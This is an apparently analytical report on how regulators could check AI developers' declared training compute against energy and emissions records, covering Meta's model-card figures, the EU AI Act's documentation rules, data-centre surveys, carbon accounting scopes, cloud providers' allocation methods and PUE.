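If a developer in Meta's position had wanted to hide half of the largest training run, it would have reported 15.42 million accelerator-hours, and the same multiplication would have given 4,465 tonnes. A regulator who reversed the calculation would have got the reported hours back and found no discrepancy. The market-based figures wouldn't have exposed the gap either, because Meta matches its electricity with renewable energy and reports zero for all three models.

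Meta published the estimate to show the climate impact of its models, but outsiders have had trouble working out what the figure includes. On Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model card, the user mrchrisadams asked about the method in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*. The card's methodology link led to a paper that seemed to be about Google. The same user then found a fuller explanation in Meta's paper on the earlier Llama 2 models. For those models, Meta had used each chip's rated power to estimate the power it drew, and had left out networking, cooling and the other parts of the servers.

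If Meta left out the same things for Llama 3.1, a meter would have recorded much more electricity than the model card implies. The largest model's accelerator-hours come to 21.6 GWh at rated power, or about 42 GWh with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. A regulator that mistook the card's energy figure for a building's metered electricity, and removed those allowances, would conclude that the chips ran for about half as long as they did.

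Later disclosures follow the same pattern. Training Llama 4 took 7.38 million accelerator-hours and emitted an estimated 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the model card, *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. This is 0.271 kilograms per accelerator-hour, 7% less than for Llama 3.1. The drop could come from a cleaner grid, a different allowance for cooling or a newer emission factor, but the published figures don't show which.

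Accelerator-hours can be used to check training compute, and the carbon figure adds nothing to that check. For Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Spread over 30.84 million accelerator-hours, this implies a utilisation of 34%, which is within the normal range for a large run. The check is informative because the parameter and token counts have a separate origin from the hours.

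### Research estimates have the same problem

Academic studies of AI's environmental impact usually don't provide independent figures. Researchers rarely have access to the meters, so they estimate energy use with the same formulas.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face at about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Where a developer had disclosed emissions or energy, they gave that priority. For the many models without such a disclosure they estimated the compute first and worked forwards. Leaving aside the conversion from seconds to hours, their formula is:

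emissions = (n × p × r × PUE) × (C ÷ (θ × n × r) × a) × f

The first bracket is the power of the whole system: n is the number of chips, p the rated power of each, and r a factor for how efficiently they run. The second bracket is the training time: C is the training compute, θ is the speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and a is an allowance for restarts and debugging. The emission factor is f. Since n and r appear once above the line and once below it, they cancel:

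emissions = C × p × PUE × a × f ÷ θ

For a given chip, building and grid, estimated emissions are the compute multiplied by a constant. This method is sensible for estimating a total across thousands of models, because errors in individual estimates can partly offset one another. But the calculation does not use the number of chips, and if a developer understated its compute by half, its estimated emissions would also halve.

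Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the energy used to train 234 models in Epoch AI's database by multiplying accelerator-hours by rated power. For 131 models, they could calculate the hours from the reported number of chips and length of training. For the other 103, they divided the training compute by the chip's peak speed and assumed a utilisation of about 27%, which they got by comparing the two methods on models that had data for both. The energy estimates for those 103 models are therefore not independent of the compute figures.

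Even the first group, which includes GPT-4, would often fail as a check. Morand and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 57 million accelerator-hours and 32.8 GWh, including 5.4 GWh for cooling and other infrastructure. The hours come from Epoch AI's data and rest on the same second-hand reports as Epoch AI's compute estimate, so the energy figure is not an independent check on that estimate.

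Measured figures for individual models are rare. Hugging Face has offered developers a field for training emissions since 2022, and the field relies on CodeCarbon, a program that logs the power of the hardware during training. According to Wang and colleagues, fewer than 0.2% of the site's repositories have the field filled in.

If measured figures were more common, dividing emissions or energy by compute would become a useful test. Wang and colleagues propose such a ratio, which they call AI training carbon intensity, to compare how cleanly different developers train. The Green Software Foundation's extension of its software standard to AI includes a similar option, a score per FLOP. A developer that halved its declared compute but reported its metered emissions honestly would double its score and look unusually dirty beside competitors with similar chips on similar grids. Developers that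 want a good environmental score would therefore have a reason not to understate their compute. The ratio has this effect only if the emissions are calculated from measured electricity. If they are calculated from the declared compute, understating the compute lowers both figures in proportion and leaves the score unchanged.

### What the AI Act accepts as an energy figure

The Joint Research Centre's study suggested the AI Act's technical documentation as one source for an energy check, but the energy figure in that documentation may itself be calculated from compute. Under Annex XI of the Act, a provider that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computing resources it used. It can multiply its accelerator-hours by rated power, or even start from its FLOP figure, and still meet the legal requirement.

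The hypothetical developer from the earlier calculations used 720,000 accelerator-hours and performed 1.0 × 10^24 operations. Suppose it declared half of each. Using the same rated power and allowances as before, it would calculate its energy consumption as about 495,000 kilowatt-hours. From that figure, a regulator would calculate 5 × 10^23 operations, matching the false declaration. The meters, however, would have recorded about 1 million kilowatt-hours, from which the regulator would calculate 1.0 × 10^24 operations. The regulator would then see the twofold gap, although it might still have an innocent explanation.

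The Act doesn't prescribe a method. According to Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026), providers can use any reasonable approach until the EU has harmonised standards, and the Commission's progress report on those is not due until August 2028. The Foundation has an interest here because it is promoting its own method, but it also defends the Act's preference for energy over carbon because kilowatt-hours are easier to measure and verify, and mean the same thing in every country. That is true of meter readings, but an energy figure calculated from accelerator-hours is no easier to verify than the hours themselves.

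Providers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act, record this information in the code's Model Documentation Form. They enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours and describe how they measured or estimated it. The form also covers inference (running the finished model for users). The description of the method may be the most valuable part for a regulator, who should be able to tell from it whether the number came from a meter.

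Only authorities see the energy entries, and the AI Office can demand them without prior notice. Journalists, researchers and competitors can't check them against other figures, so a suspicious figure would come to light only if an official looked for it. But providers have less reason to withhold detailed readings from officials bound by confidentiality than from the public.

The form also lets a developer leave out the energy figure if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", in the words of the Green Software Foundation, which considers this a loophole. Some exemption is probably fair, since a company that rents chips by the hour may have no access to the building's meters. But in those cases a separate company holds an electricity record and has no stake in the compute declaration. If the cloud provider doesn't share that record, the regulator loses the most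 independent figure available, though the developer has done nothing wrong. The Commission would then have to find out who runs the data centre and seek the readings there.

### Data-centre records in the EU and the United States

Four kinds of record are more likely to be independent of the declared compute, because companies compile them mainly from meters and electricity bills, for purposes unrelated to training compute. The first is the EU's database of data centres, which Ebert, Alder and colleagues explain in *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024). The second is a planned American survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) covers the official notice. The other two, disclosures under California's SB 253 and companies' own environmental reports, cover whole companies.

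| Record | Unit | Threshold | Frequency | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | Energy use of each site and of its computing equipment | 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly | Aggregate indicators |
| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Energy use of each site | 1 MW of computing equipment | Yearly | Aggregate statistics |
| California SB 253 | Tonnes of greenhouse gas for each company | Revenue above $1 billion | Yearly | Each company's figures |
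| Environmental reports | Usually megawatt-hours and tonnes for each company | None where voluntary | Usually yearly | Whatever the company publishes |

The EU database and the American survey both have size thresholds low enough to include a data centre that could train a model with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in a few months. On Epoch AI's allowance for servers, 1 megawatt of computing equipment would support about 785 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need just over a year to perform that many operations. Training such a model in a few months at one site would therefore require several megawatts.

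In the EU, data centre operators have to measure the energy used by their computing equipment as well as by the whole site. They normally measure the equipment's use at the uninterruptible power supply, the system that keeps servers running during a power cut. If a site has none, they can measure at the power distribution units or at another point they specify. Measuring at the computers themselves would be more accurate, but Ebert and colleagues explain that a study for the Commission found this impractical because many data centres rent space to other companies and have no access to their customers' equipment. The reading is still a measurement of electricity, and it already excludes most of the cooling, so a regulator has one less step when working back from energy to compute.

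Outsiders can learn little from the European Commission's data centre database, because the Commission publishes indicators such as average PUE only in aggregate. Operators are also supposed to publish their own information, but the underlying directive exempts business secrets. The Commission is better placed to use the data, since it runs the database and also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. However, the database's rules were not written to settle whether the Commission's AI Office may legally use figures that companies supplied for energy policy. The database also covers only sites in the EU, while the AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

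Germany's law goes further. It covers data centres from 300 kilowatts and requires their operators to tell each customer once a year how much energy was attributable to that customer. A developer that rents space in a German data centre should therefore receive a figure for its own equipment alone, taken from the operator's records, and would find it harder to claim that the information was unavailable. The annual figure still combines training with everything else the developer did there.

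The United States has no comparable national record yet. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey on Form EIA-872. It expects about 1,400 responses a year and plans to start in 2027 with data for 2026. Comments are open until 26 January 2027. The survey would cover both separate buildings and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

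The official notice doesn't list the survey questions or state whether companies must respond. In April, a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren had described the agency's pilot studies as leading to a mandatory nationwide survey. The pilots are voluntary. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. Its questions covered electricity consumption, energy sources, cooling and "server metrics". If the national form kept the questions on server metrics, it might record something about the computing equipment as well as the electricity, though perhaps not the type of accelerator.

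Confidentiality would limit the survey's use more than any missing question. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law reserves the data for statistical purposes, so a regulator could not obtain a company's answers to enforce an AI law. This protection is justified because companies answer more candidly when their answers can't be used against them. But even if EIA held an accurate meter reading for the site of a disputed training run, neither California nor the European Commission could see it.

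Other American measures might provide more data on individual sites. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, an annual survey of electricity suppliers. A supplier has no stake in how much compute its customer declares. If EIA publishes the new data for each supplier, as it does with much of Form 861, the figure for a small utility with one large data centre might be close to that site's consumption.

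The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. But Meta's 16,384 H100s would have drawn only about 22.5 megawatts at rated power with the usual allowances, so a company could train a model with nearly four times the European compute threshold at a site too small for the register.

A bill in the House of Representatives would come closest to giving outsiders an independent energy figure. The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in late October 2026 by Eugene Vindman, a Democrat from Virginia, is meant to inform people who live near data centres. It would have the EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, and would require operators to disclose who owned each one and how much energy and water it used. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading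 information could be fined up to $1 million a day (Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Even if the bill passed, the published figures would describe buildings, not training runs.

### Company inventories, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253), which is separate from the state's frontier AI law (SB 53), applies to American companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions every year from 2026, and Scope 3 from 2027, following the GHG Protocol. The state's air regulator set the first deadline for 10 August 2026 and promised not to penalise companies for incomplete first reports if they had made a good-faith effort.

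These reports are useful as a check because the public can read them and because, for the sites a company runs, they should start from meter readings or bills. But the law's basic requirement is for tonnes of emissions, so unless a company also publishes kilowatt-hours, a regulator would still have to work out the emission factor.

Google's 2025 environmental report puts its data centres' electricity use at 30.8 million megawatt-hours in 2024. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 0.03% of that, based on the 9.5 GWh estimated earlier for H100s. The total is independent of any compute declaration, but Google could have trained several such models, or none, without visibly changing it. Meta has published electricity use for each of its data centres, which narrows the comparison considerably for a run at a single site.

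OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to assess because neither had published a company-wide emissions inventory by the end of 2025. Anthropic has stated in the documentation for its Claude models that outside experts analyse its carbon footprint every year, so some inventory presumably exists, but it has not included the results. Both companies have revenue far above SB 253's threshold, but it is unclear whether either filed a report by the August deadline. Even a complete Scope 1 and 2 report might include little of the emissions from their training, because both rent much of their computing, and emissions from rented computing usually belong in Scope 3.

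## Who records the electricity of rented and self-powered data centres

The electricity for a training run can appear in the developer's energy account, another company's, or both, depending on who runs the data centre, who owns the servers and who generates the power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

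### Whose account the electricity enters

A company's organisational boundary determines which electricity it counts as its own. The GHG Protocol lets a company draw this boundary by share of ownership, financial control or operational control. Data-centre companies mostly use operational control, so they count the sites and equipment whose operating policies they can set. They report the electricity they buy for those sites and equipment under Scope 2. If a supplier has operational control instead, the electricity belongs in the supplier's Scope 2 and the AI developer's Scope 3.

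The hypothetical developer's training run used 1 GWh in 30 days. The table shows where that electricity would usually appear.

| Arrangement | Who holds the meter | Developer's account | Other company's account | Could an outsider find the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own building | Developer | Scope 2 | None | Only inside a yearly total |
| Leased space (colocation) | Landlord | Scope 2 for the servers, Scope 3 for cooling | Scope 2 for cooling, though practice varies | No, other tenants share the total |
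| Rented cloud machines | Cloud company | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | No, but the developer may get monthly estimates |
| Own gas generators | Gas supplier for the fuel, developer for the electricity | Scope 1 | None | Only inside a yearly total for fuel |

### The developer's own building

A developer with its own building is the electricity supplier's customer, so it has the bills and counts the whole 1 GWh. The largest owners' accounts are harder for outsiders to interpret because these companies do so much else with their chips. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models. The other half goes to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and to internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work accounts for slightly under half of the total.

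Even a regulator with exact readings from Google's meters would therefore have to roughly halve the total to estimate the electricity used for Google's own frontier AI work, and that figure would still cover far more than one training run. The electricity that cloud customers use also appears in both Google's Scope 2 account and the customers' Scope 3 accounts, so adding up several companies' reports would count it twice.

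Google has much better internal records. It logs each machine's power every hour and which internal software services used the machine, according to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*. If the logs show which machines worked on a particular training run, Google could add up the electricity those machines used. A regulator that asked for this total would be relying on the developer's own logs, but the total would at least be based on measurements.

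### Leased space

In colocation, a developer installs its own servers in a building where a landlord provides power and cooling. The landlord usually holds the electricity contract, but if the landlord rents the building, the contract may belong to the building's owner. The developer pays for its electricity directly or as part of its fees.

Landlord and tenant can easily disagree about who has operational control. The tenant controls the servers and the landlord controls the cooling, lighting and backup power, but one contract covers all the electricity. BSR's *GHG Emissions Accounting, Renewable Energy Purchases, and Zero-Carbon Reporting* (2017), a working paper from a sustainability organisation for businesses, identified six ways for the two companies to apply the Scope 2 rules. In three of them, both companies count some of the same electricity in Scope 2. It is also possible that neither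 company counts it.

BSR wrote the paper for tenants that wanted to claim renewable energy their landlords had bought but couldn't because of double-counting. After consulting the World Resources Institute for more than a year, BSR recommended that the tenant count the servers' electricity in Scope 2 and the landlord count the rest. With a PUE of 1.08, the tenant would report about 926,000 kilowatt-hours for the hypothetical run and the landlord about 74,000.

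A regulator needs to know whether a company follows this split. If the regulator wrongly assumed that the tenant's 926,000 kilowatt-hours included cooling, it would divide by 1.08 a second time and get an answer 7% too low. In a less efficient building with a PUE of 1.5, the same mistake would make the answer a third too low.

How the tenant got its figure matters even more. BSR leaves tenants to monitor or estimate their own servers' electricity use, and suggests using either an equipment inventory or data from the landlord's energy-management system. A figure based on an inventory has the same weakness as one based on accelerator-hours, because it depends on what the developer says it installed. A landlord's reading of the power going to the tenant's racks would be independent of the developer's claims.

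Some landlords already give tenants emissions and PUE figures. Equinix, which runs about 270 data centres, does so through a customer portal. But a landlord's annual report gives outsiders only combined figures for all its tenants. Practice also still varies between companies, as Akamai's *Strengthening Our Emissions Accounting Process* describes from a tenant's point of view. A working group at GHG Protocol (2025) has been revising the rules on operational control and leased assets. Clearer rules might end these differences, but the combined standard is not due until late 2028.

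### Rented cloud machines

A cloud customer rents the servers as well as the space. The cloud company owns the chips, runs the building and pays for the electricity. The customer's bill lists what it rented, for how long and at what price, but normally not the kilowatt-hours used. The hypothetical developer would see 720,000 accelerator-hours, and any energy figure it calculated from those hours couldn't be used to check them.

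It can be hard to tell which company should count a rented data centre's electricity in its Scope 2. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that its chips have the combined peak speed of about 300,000 H100s. If xAI still sets the site's operating policies, the electricity belongs in xAI's Scope 2 and Anthropic's Scope 3. If the contract gives Anthropic that authority, Anthropic could have to count the electricity in its own Scope 2. A reader would need to know the contract terms to tell whether either company's account included Colossus 1.

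A customer without physical data can estimate its supplier's emissions by multiplying its bill by an average for the supplier's industry, in kilograms of greenhouse gas per dollar. If the hypothetical developer paid $2.50 per accelerator-hour, or $1.8 million in all, and used a factor of 0.2 kilograms per dollar, it would report 360 tonnes. If the price had been 30% higher, it would have reported 468 tonnes for the same chips, hours and electricity.

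A price change of that size is realistic. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% that year, and suggested that Anthropic might be paying a large premium for Colossus 1. A spending-based estimate mostly tracks such price changes, and nobody can work out from it how much electricity was used.

The bill is much more informative than the emissions estimate. Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's computing capacity from the total power of the data centres it rents, which OpenAI had disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It also made a second estimate from plausible hourly prices and press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. The two methods gave broadly similar answers. A regulator with the invoices wouldn't have to guess the price, and could probably read the hours directly.

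### How Amazon, Google and Microsoft divide electricity among customers

The three largest cloud companies each have a tool that assigns a customer a share of the emissions from the company's data centres. These figures are better than estimates based on the customer's spending. A regulator could ask a developer for them, but the cloud companies calculate them by dividing up emissions in several stages, and designed them for climate reporting.

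Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, starts with the electricity used each month in each of its regions, such as Frankfurt or Ohio. It takes this from electricity invoices where it can and estimates the rest. According to Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025), it then divides a region's emissions in three steps:

1. Among types of server rack, in proportion to their planned power draw, which is the average power Amazon expects a rack to need at busy times.
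2. Among cloud services, in proportion to how much each used the racks.
3. Among customers, in proportion to how much they used each service. For services without racks of their own, Amazon uses revenue before discounts instead.

In Amazon's example, a region has 500 tonnes of emissions. One type of rack has 80% of the planned power draw, so it is assigned 400 tonnes. A service responsible for a quarter of those racks' use is assigned 100 tonnes, and a customer with half of that service's use is assigned 50 tonnes.

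Planned power draw is a poor substitute for metering each rack. When accelerators work harder, a region's total electricity use rises, but Amazon's method spreads the increase over every rack in the region. Suppose a region used 10 GWh in a month and accelerator racks accounted for 80% of the planned draw. Amazon's tool would assign them 8 GWh. If they actually used 9 GWh, their customers' figures would be 11% too low.

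For a customer that rents accelerators, the result is therefore roughly the number of accelerator-hours times a constant. This is still better than the developer's own calculation, because the hours come from Amazon's records. But a regulator that could get Amazon's cooperation would learn more by asking for the hours themselves.

Amazon's figures are monthly, go back 38 months and are broken down by region and service. AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Release Notes* state that the company will replace each year's estimates with invoiced data by the following June. AWS also found that it had overestimated location-based emissions in Frankfurt by about 29% between January 2024 and March 2025, and had underestimated emissions in Mumbai and Calgary from January 2026. An error of 29% would use up nearly all of the 30% margin that the European Commission allows in a compute declaration.

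AWS's *Calculate your energy usage* shows customers how to do the first step of the backward calculation, from location-based emissions to electricity. This calculation is more reliable than one for a whole company because each region has its own figure, so the customer doesn't have to separate the emissions from several grids. AWS offers the result "for informational purposes only" and does not support the method in its Cape Town and central Canadian regions because of their power infrastructure.

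Google starts with finer data, the hourly power readings from each machine. It separates the electricity a machine uses for work from what it uses when idle. If several internal services share a machine, Google divides the electricity used for work among them according to how much each used the CPU, the general-purpose processor. That could be misleading for AI training, where accelerators do most of the arithmetic, but a large training run probably doesn't share its machines.

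The greater problem arises when Google later divides emissions among the products it sells. It splits emissions between products that rely on the same internal service in the same place in proportion to their list prices. Suppose two kinds of accelerator fall under one service and use the same power, but one costs three times as much per hour. If customers rented each for the same number of hours and the two used 4 GWh in total, Google's method would assign 1 GWh to the cheaper accelerator and 3 GWh to the other, although each had used 2 GWh.

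Google starts from hourly readings but shows Google Cloud customers only monthly totals by product, project and region. It provides energy figures only to customers in a private preview. The reports omit some products. From the January 2026 data onward, Google assigns previously unallocated emissions from running AI models.

Microsoft publishes less detail. Its *Calculation methodology for Azure emissions* combines computing, storage and data transfer into a single usage factor for each customer in each region, but doesn't explain how an hour on an accelerator is weighted against stored files. Results are given only in tonnes of emissions. An older version of the methodology left out several regions, including those in China, and the emissions from constructing data-centre buildings. Customers can see monthly figures for the past 12 months, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure carbon optimization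 (Preview)*, so a regulator that opened an inquiry 18 months after a training run would need the developer to have saved the figures.

Monthly data can still reveal a run that is large compared with the developer's other work. If the hypothetical developer did all its computing in the cloud, it would use about 0.74 GWh of electricity in an ordinary 30-day month and 1.74 GWh in the month of the run.

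For the largest developers, a monthly electricity total covers too long a period to reveal a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, 300,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 23 hours. They would use about 9.5 GWh, which is only 3% of what the site would use in a month at full power. If the chips were busy with other work for the rest of the month, the monthly total would look no different from one without the run.

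### Sites that generate their own power

Some data centres burn gas on site instead of buying all their electricity from the grid. The emissions from that gas count as Scope 1 for whoever operates the generators. If the generators supply the whole site, the developer's Scope 2 emissions there are zero, and a regulator that looked only at Scope 2 would miss the training run.

If a separate power company owns and operates the generators and sells the electricity to the developer, the emissions from the fuel fall in the power company's Scope 1 and those from the purchased electricity fall in the developer's Scope 2. Similarly, if xAI burned gas in Memphis to run the chips it rents to Anthropic, the emissions would normally fall in xAI's Scope 1, even though the model was Anthropic's.

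To estimate electricity from fuel emissions, a regulator needs the efficiency of the generators, which is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity:

electricity = emissions ÷ emission factor of the fuel × efficiency

Natural gas releases about 0.18 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat. Suppose the hypothetical run took its 1 GWh from a gas generator that was 35% efficient. The generator would burn gas containing 2.86 GWh of heat and emit about 514 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A regulator calculating the electricity from those emissions would get 1 GWh if it knew the generator's efficiency, but 1.57 GWh if it assumed 55%.

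Both percentages are realistic. A simple-cycle turbine lets its hot exhaust escape and might convert about 35% of the fuel's heat into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to drive a second turbine and can exceed 55%. Efficiency also falls when a turbine runs below full power, so the manufacturer's figure may be too high for a site whose demand varies. If the regulator knew enough about the equipment to narrow the efficiency to 32–38%, its estimate would be within 9%.

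On-site gas is easier to verify in some ways than bought electricity. Renewable certificates apply only to bought electricity, so a company can't use them to reduce its Scope 1 emissions to zero. The gas supplier's bills also give an independent record of the fuel. Operators normally meter the electricity their generators produce, so a regulator that could demand those readings wouldn't need to calculate it from fuel use.

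AI developers increasingly use data centres powered by on-site gas. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the Better Data Center Project, which tracks how data centres get their power, estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts, or roughly a quarter, of the capacity Anthropic has contracted at identified sites. Simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of that gas capacity. If they were 35% efficient, and the other 20% were combined-cycle plants running for the same hours at 55% efficiency, the average efficiency would be about 38%. Someone who calculated the electricity from the fuel burned, assuming 55% efficiency throughout, would overestimate it by almost half.

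The study also reports that Anthropic has paid $3.4 billion to secure commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. Buying the generators doesn't determine which company reports the emissions from their fuel under Scope 1, because Anthropic could have a landlord or a power company operate them.

### Asking cloud companies for usage records

A regulator could avoid most of these conversions by asking cloud companies what their customers used. Erben and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to comparing estimates, and consider it technically feasible because cloud companies already collect detailed data for billing and for monitoring their machines.

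They suggest asking the cloud company what type of work a customer did and how much computing it used. A customer that had tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network for several weeks was probably training a large model, and more detailed activity records could help distinguish training from other uses. To estimate the amount of computing, the cloud company could apply the hardware-based formula with an assumed utilisation, or make a more precise estimate from the data traffic between chips.

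Either way, the result is only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the hypothetical developer's 720,000 accelerator-hours allow for at most 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which would rule out a training run above 10^25 on those machines. For a developer that had rented 10 million hours on the same chips, the limit would be 2.2 × 10^25. If that developer declared 8 × 10^24, the regulator could not tell from the hours alone whether it had crossed the 10^25 threshold.

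An upper limit is therefore more useful for ruling out small developers than for identifying large ones. It also covers only one cloud company. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split its training among several, and a regulator would then have to collect records from all of them.

The legal obstacles are harder to overcome than the technical ones. The AI Act lets the Commission request information from a model's provider, but a company that only rents out the chips isn't the provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even a new legal duty would require enforcing EU law abroad or getting help from other governments, particularly the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI sought to make American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

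Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme as a fallback, in which developers request records from their cloud companies and present them as proof. This seems workable for honest developers, and a regulator might use refusals to decide which developers to investigate. The scheme would do little against a developer that chose which records to show.

The cloud company that holds the records may also not be independent of the developer. When Google trains a model on its own machines, the two are the same business, so there is no outside party to ask. Separate companies can have close ties too. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and have invested in it. Even xAI, which competes with Anthropic, has a financial interest in the relationship, because Anthropic is due to pay it up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat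 a cloud company's records as though they came from a disinterested party, although these ties don't make false records likely, since the company would be taking a serious risk to protect a customer.

### Anthropic's power supply as a test of public records

Outsiders can project an AI company's electricity emissions without special access. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, Better Data Center Project listed sites, matched them with nearby power plants and on-site generators, and projected the emissions from Anthropic's electricity use in 2028.

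The study is strongest on the data centres' locations and power sources. Of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had reportedly contracted by October 2026, it could link between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites, leaving 36% to 61% with no known site. A regulator could still use a list of the known sites to decide which landlords, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to ask for meter readings.

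There is much less evidence on actual consumption. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which comes from an internal memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Better Data Center Project's emissions figures are projections from contracted capacity, so they can't be used to confirm how much electricity Anthropic uses. The central estimate for 2028 is 32 million tonnes, but the range is 17 to 38 million, mainly because the group doesn't know how hard the chips will run or how much cooling they will need.

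The study also gives an emission factor, equivalent to about 0.48 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so those tonnes can be converted back into electricity use. The central estimate implies about 67,000 GWh a year, and the full range is about 36,000 to 80,000 GWh.

The study's emission factor differs from the one a company would use in its own account. The study assumes that gas and coal plants will increase their output to meet Anthropic's new demand, and attributes the added emissions to the company. This is a reasonable way to estimate the climate impact of a new data centre, but a location-based account would use the grid average, which also includes nuclear and renewables. At the US average of about 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, 67,000 GWh would come to 23 million tonnes instead of 32 million. Someone who compared the study's figure with a future company report could mistake this difference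 in method for missing electricity.

A single training run would be too small to detect in the study's estimates of Anthropic's annual electricity use. The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, while a run of 10^25 operations on H100s would use about 0.014% of the central estimate, and a run of 10^26 about 0.14%.

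## From the building's electricity to the processors' electricity

Even if a regulator gets the exact electricity use of a training run from the building's meter, it still has to work out how much of that electricity reached the accelerators. The rest went to cooling, power conversion and other computing equipment, in proportions that vary with the building, the server design and the weather.

Epoch AI estimates how a large AI data centre's electricity use is split at full load, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. These systems belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

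| Use | Share of the site's power |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as general-purpose processors and the links between chips | 22% |
| Computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches | 9% |
| Cooling, power losses and lighting | 29% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) In the backward calculation, dividing by PUE removes cooling and power losses, and dividing by v has to remove everything else that isn't an accelerator. The 1.82 used for v so far covers only parts inside the server. Allowing another 14% for switches and other shared machines, as Epoch AI does here, would lower the estimate for the hypothetical developer's accelerators from 509,000 kilowatt-hours to 446,000.

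### What PUE measures, and where it misleads

PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, normally calculated over a year. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the consumption of computing equipment by PUE to estimate American data centres' total electricity use. A regulator would instead divide a data centre's total by its PUE to estimate what the computing equipment uses. The result includes storage and networks as well as servers, so it equals the accelerators' electricity only if everything else uses a negligible amount, as *ePACT* (2026), a paper on managing the power of AI servers, points out.

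PUE varies a lot between sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025, and cites an industry survey that found 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI video generation, uses a European survey's mean of 1.49. The 1.08 in the earlier calculations comes from adjusting the national trend. Specialised AI sites averaged 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average of 1.43, and Epoch AI subtracts the same 0.29 from the national figure for other years. If the hypothetical run used 1 GWh, a PUE of 1.08 leaves 926,000 kilowatt-hours for computing equipment, and 1.49 leaves 671,000.

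Even a correctly calculated PUE can mislead, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Suppose an air-cooled server with eight H100s uses 8.5 kilowatts for its electronics and 1.5 for its fans, and the building adds 1 kilowatt for cooling. The PUE is 11 ÷ 10, or 1.10. The operator then switches to liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips through pipes. The fans now need only 0.2 kilowatts, while pumps raise the building's cooling power to 1.2. The site uses 10% less electricity for the same work, but its PUE rises to 9.9 ÷ 8.7, or 1.14.

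The change also affects v. If the eight accelerators draw 5.6 kilowatts, the air-cooled server draws 1.79 times as much power as they do, and the liquid-cooled server draws 1.55 times as much. A regulator that applied the air-cooled figure to the liquid-cooled server would underestimate the accelerators' electricity by 13%, even with the right PUE.

Some designs make it hard to separate computing from cooling. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 accelerators. The chips need liquid cooling, but the buildings have no central system for it, so Meta put two cooling racks beside each rack of servers. These draw about 3% as much power as the servers and share their power panels. A meter on a panel would therefore count their electricity as computing, although the electricity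 for a central plant doing the same job would count as cooling.

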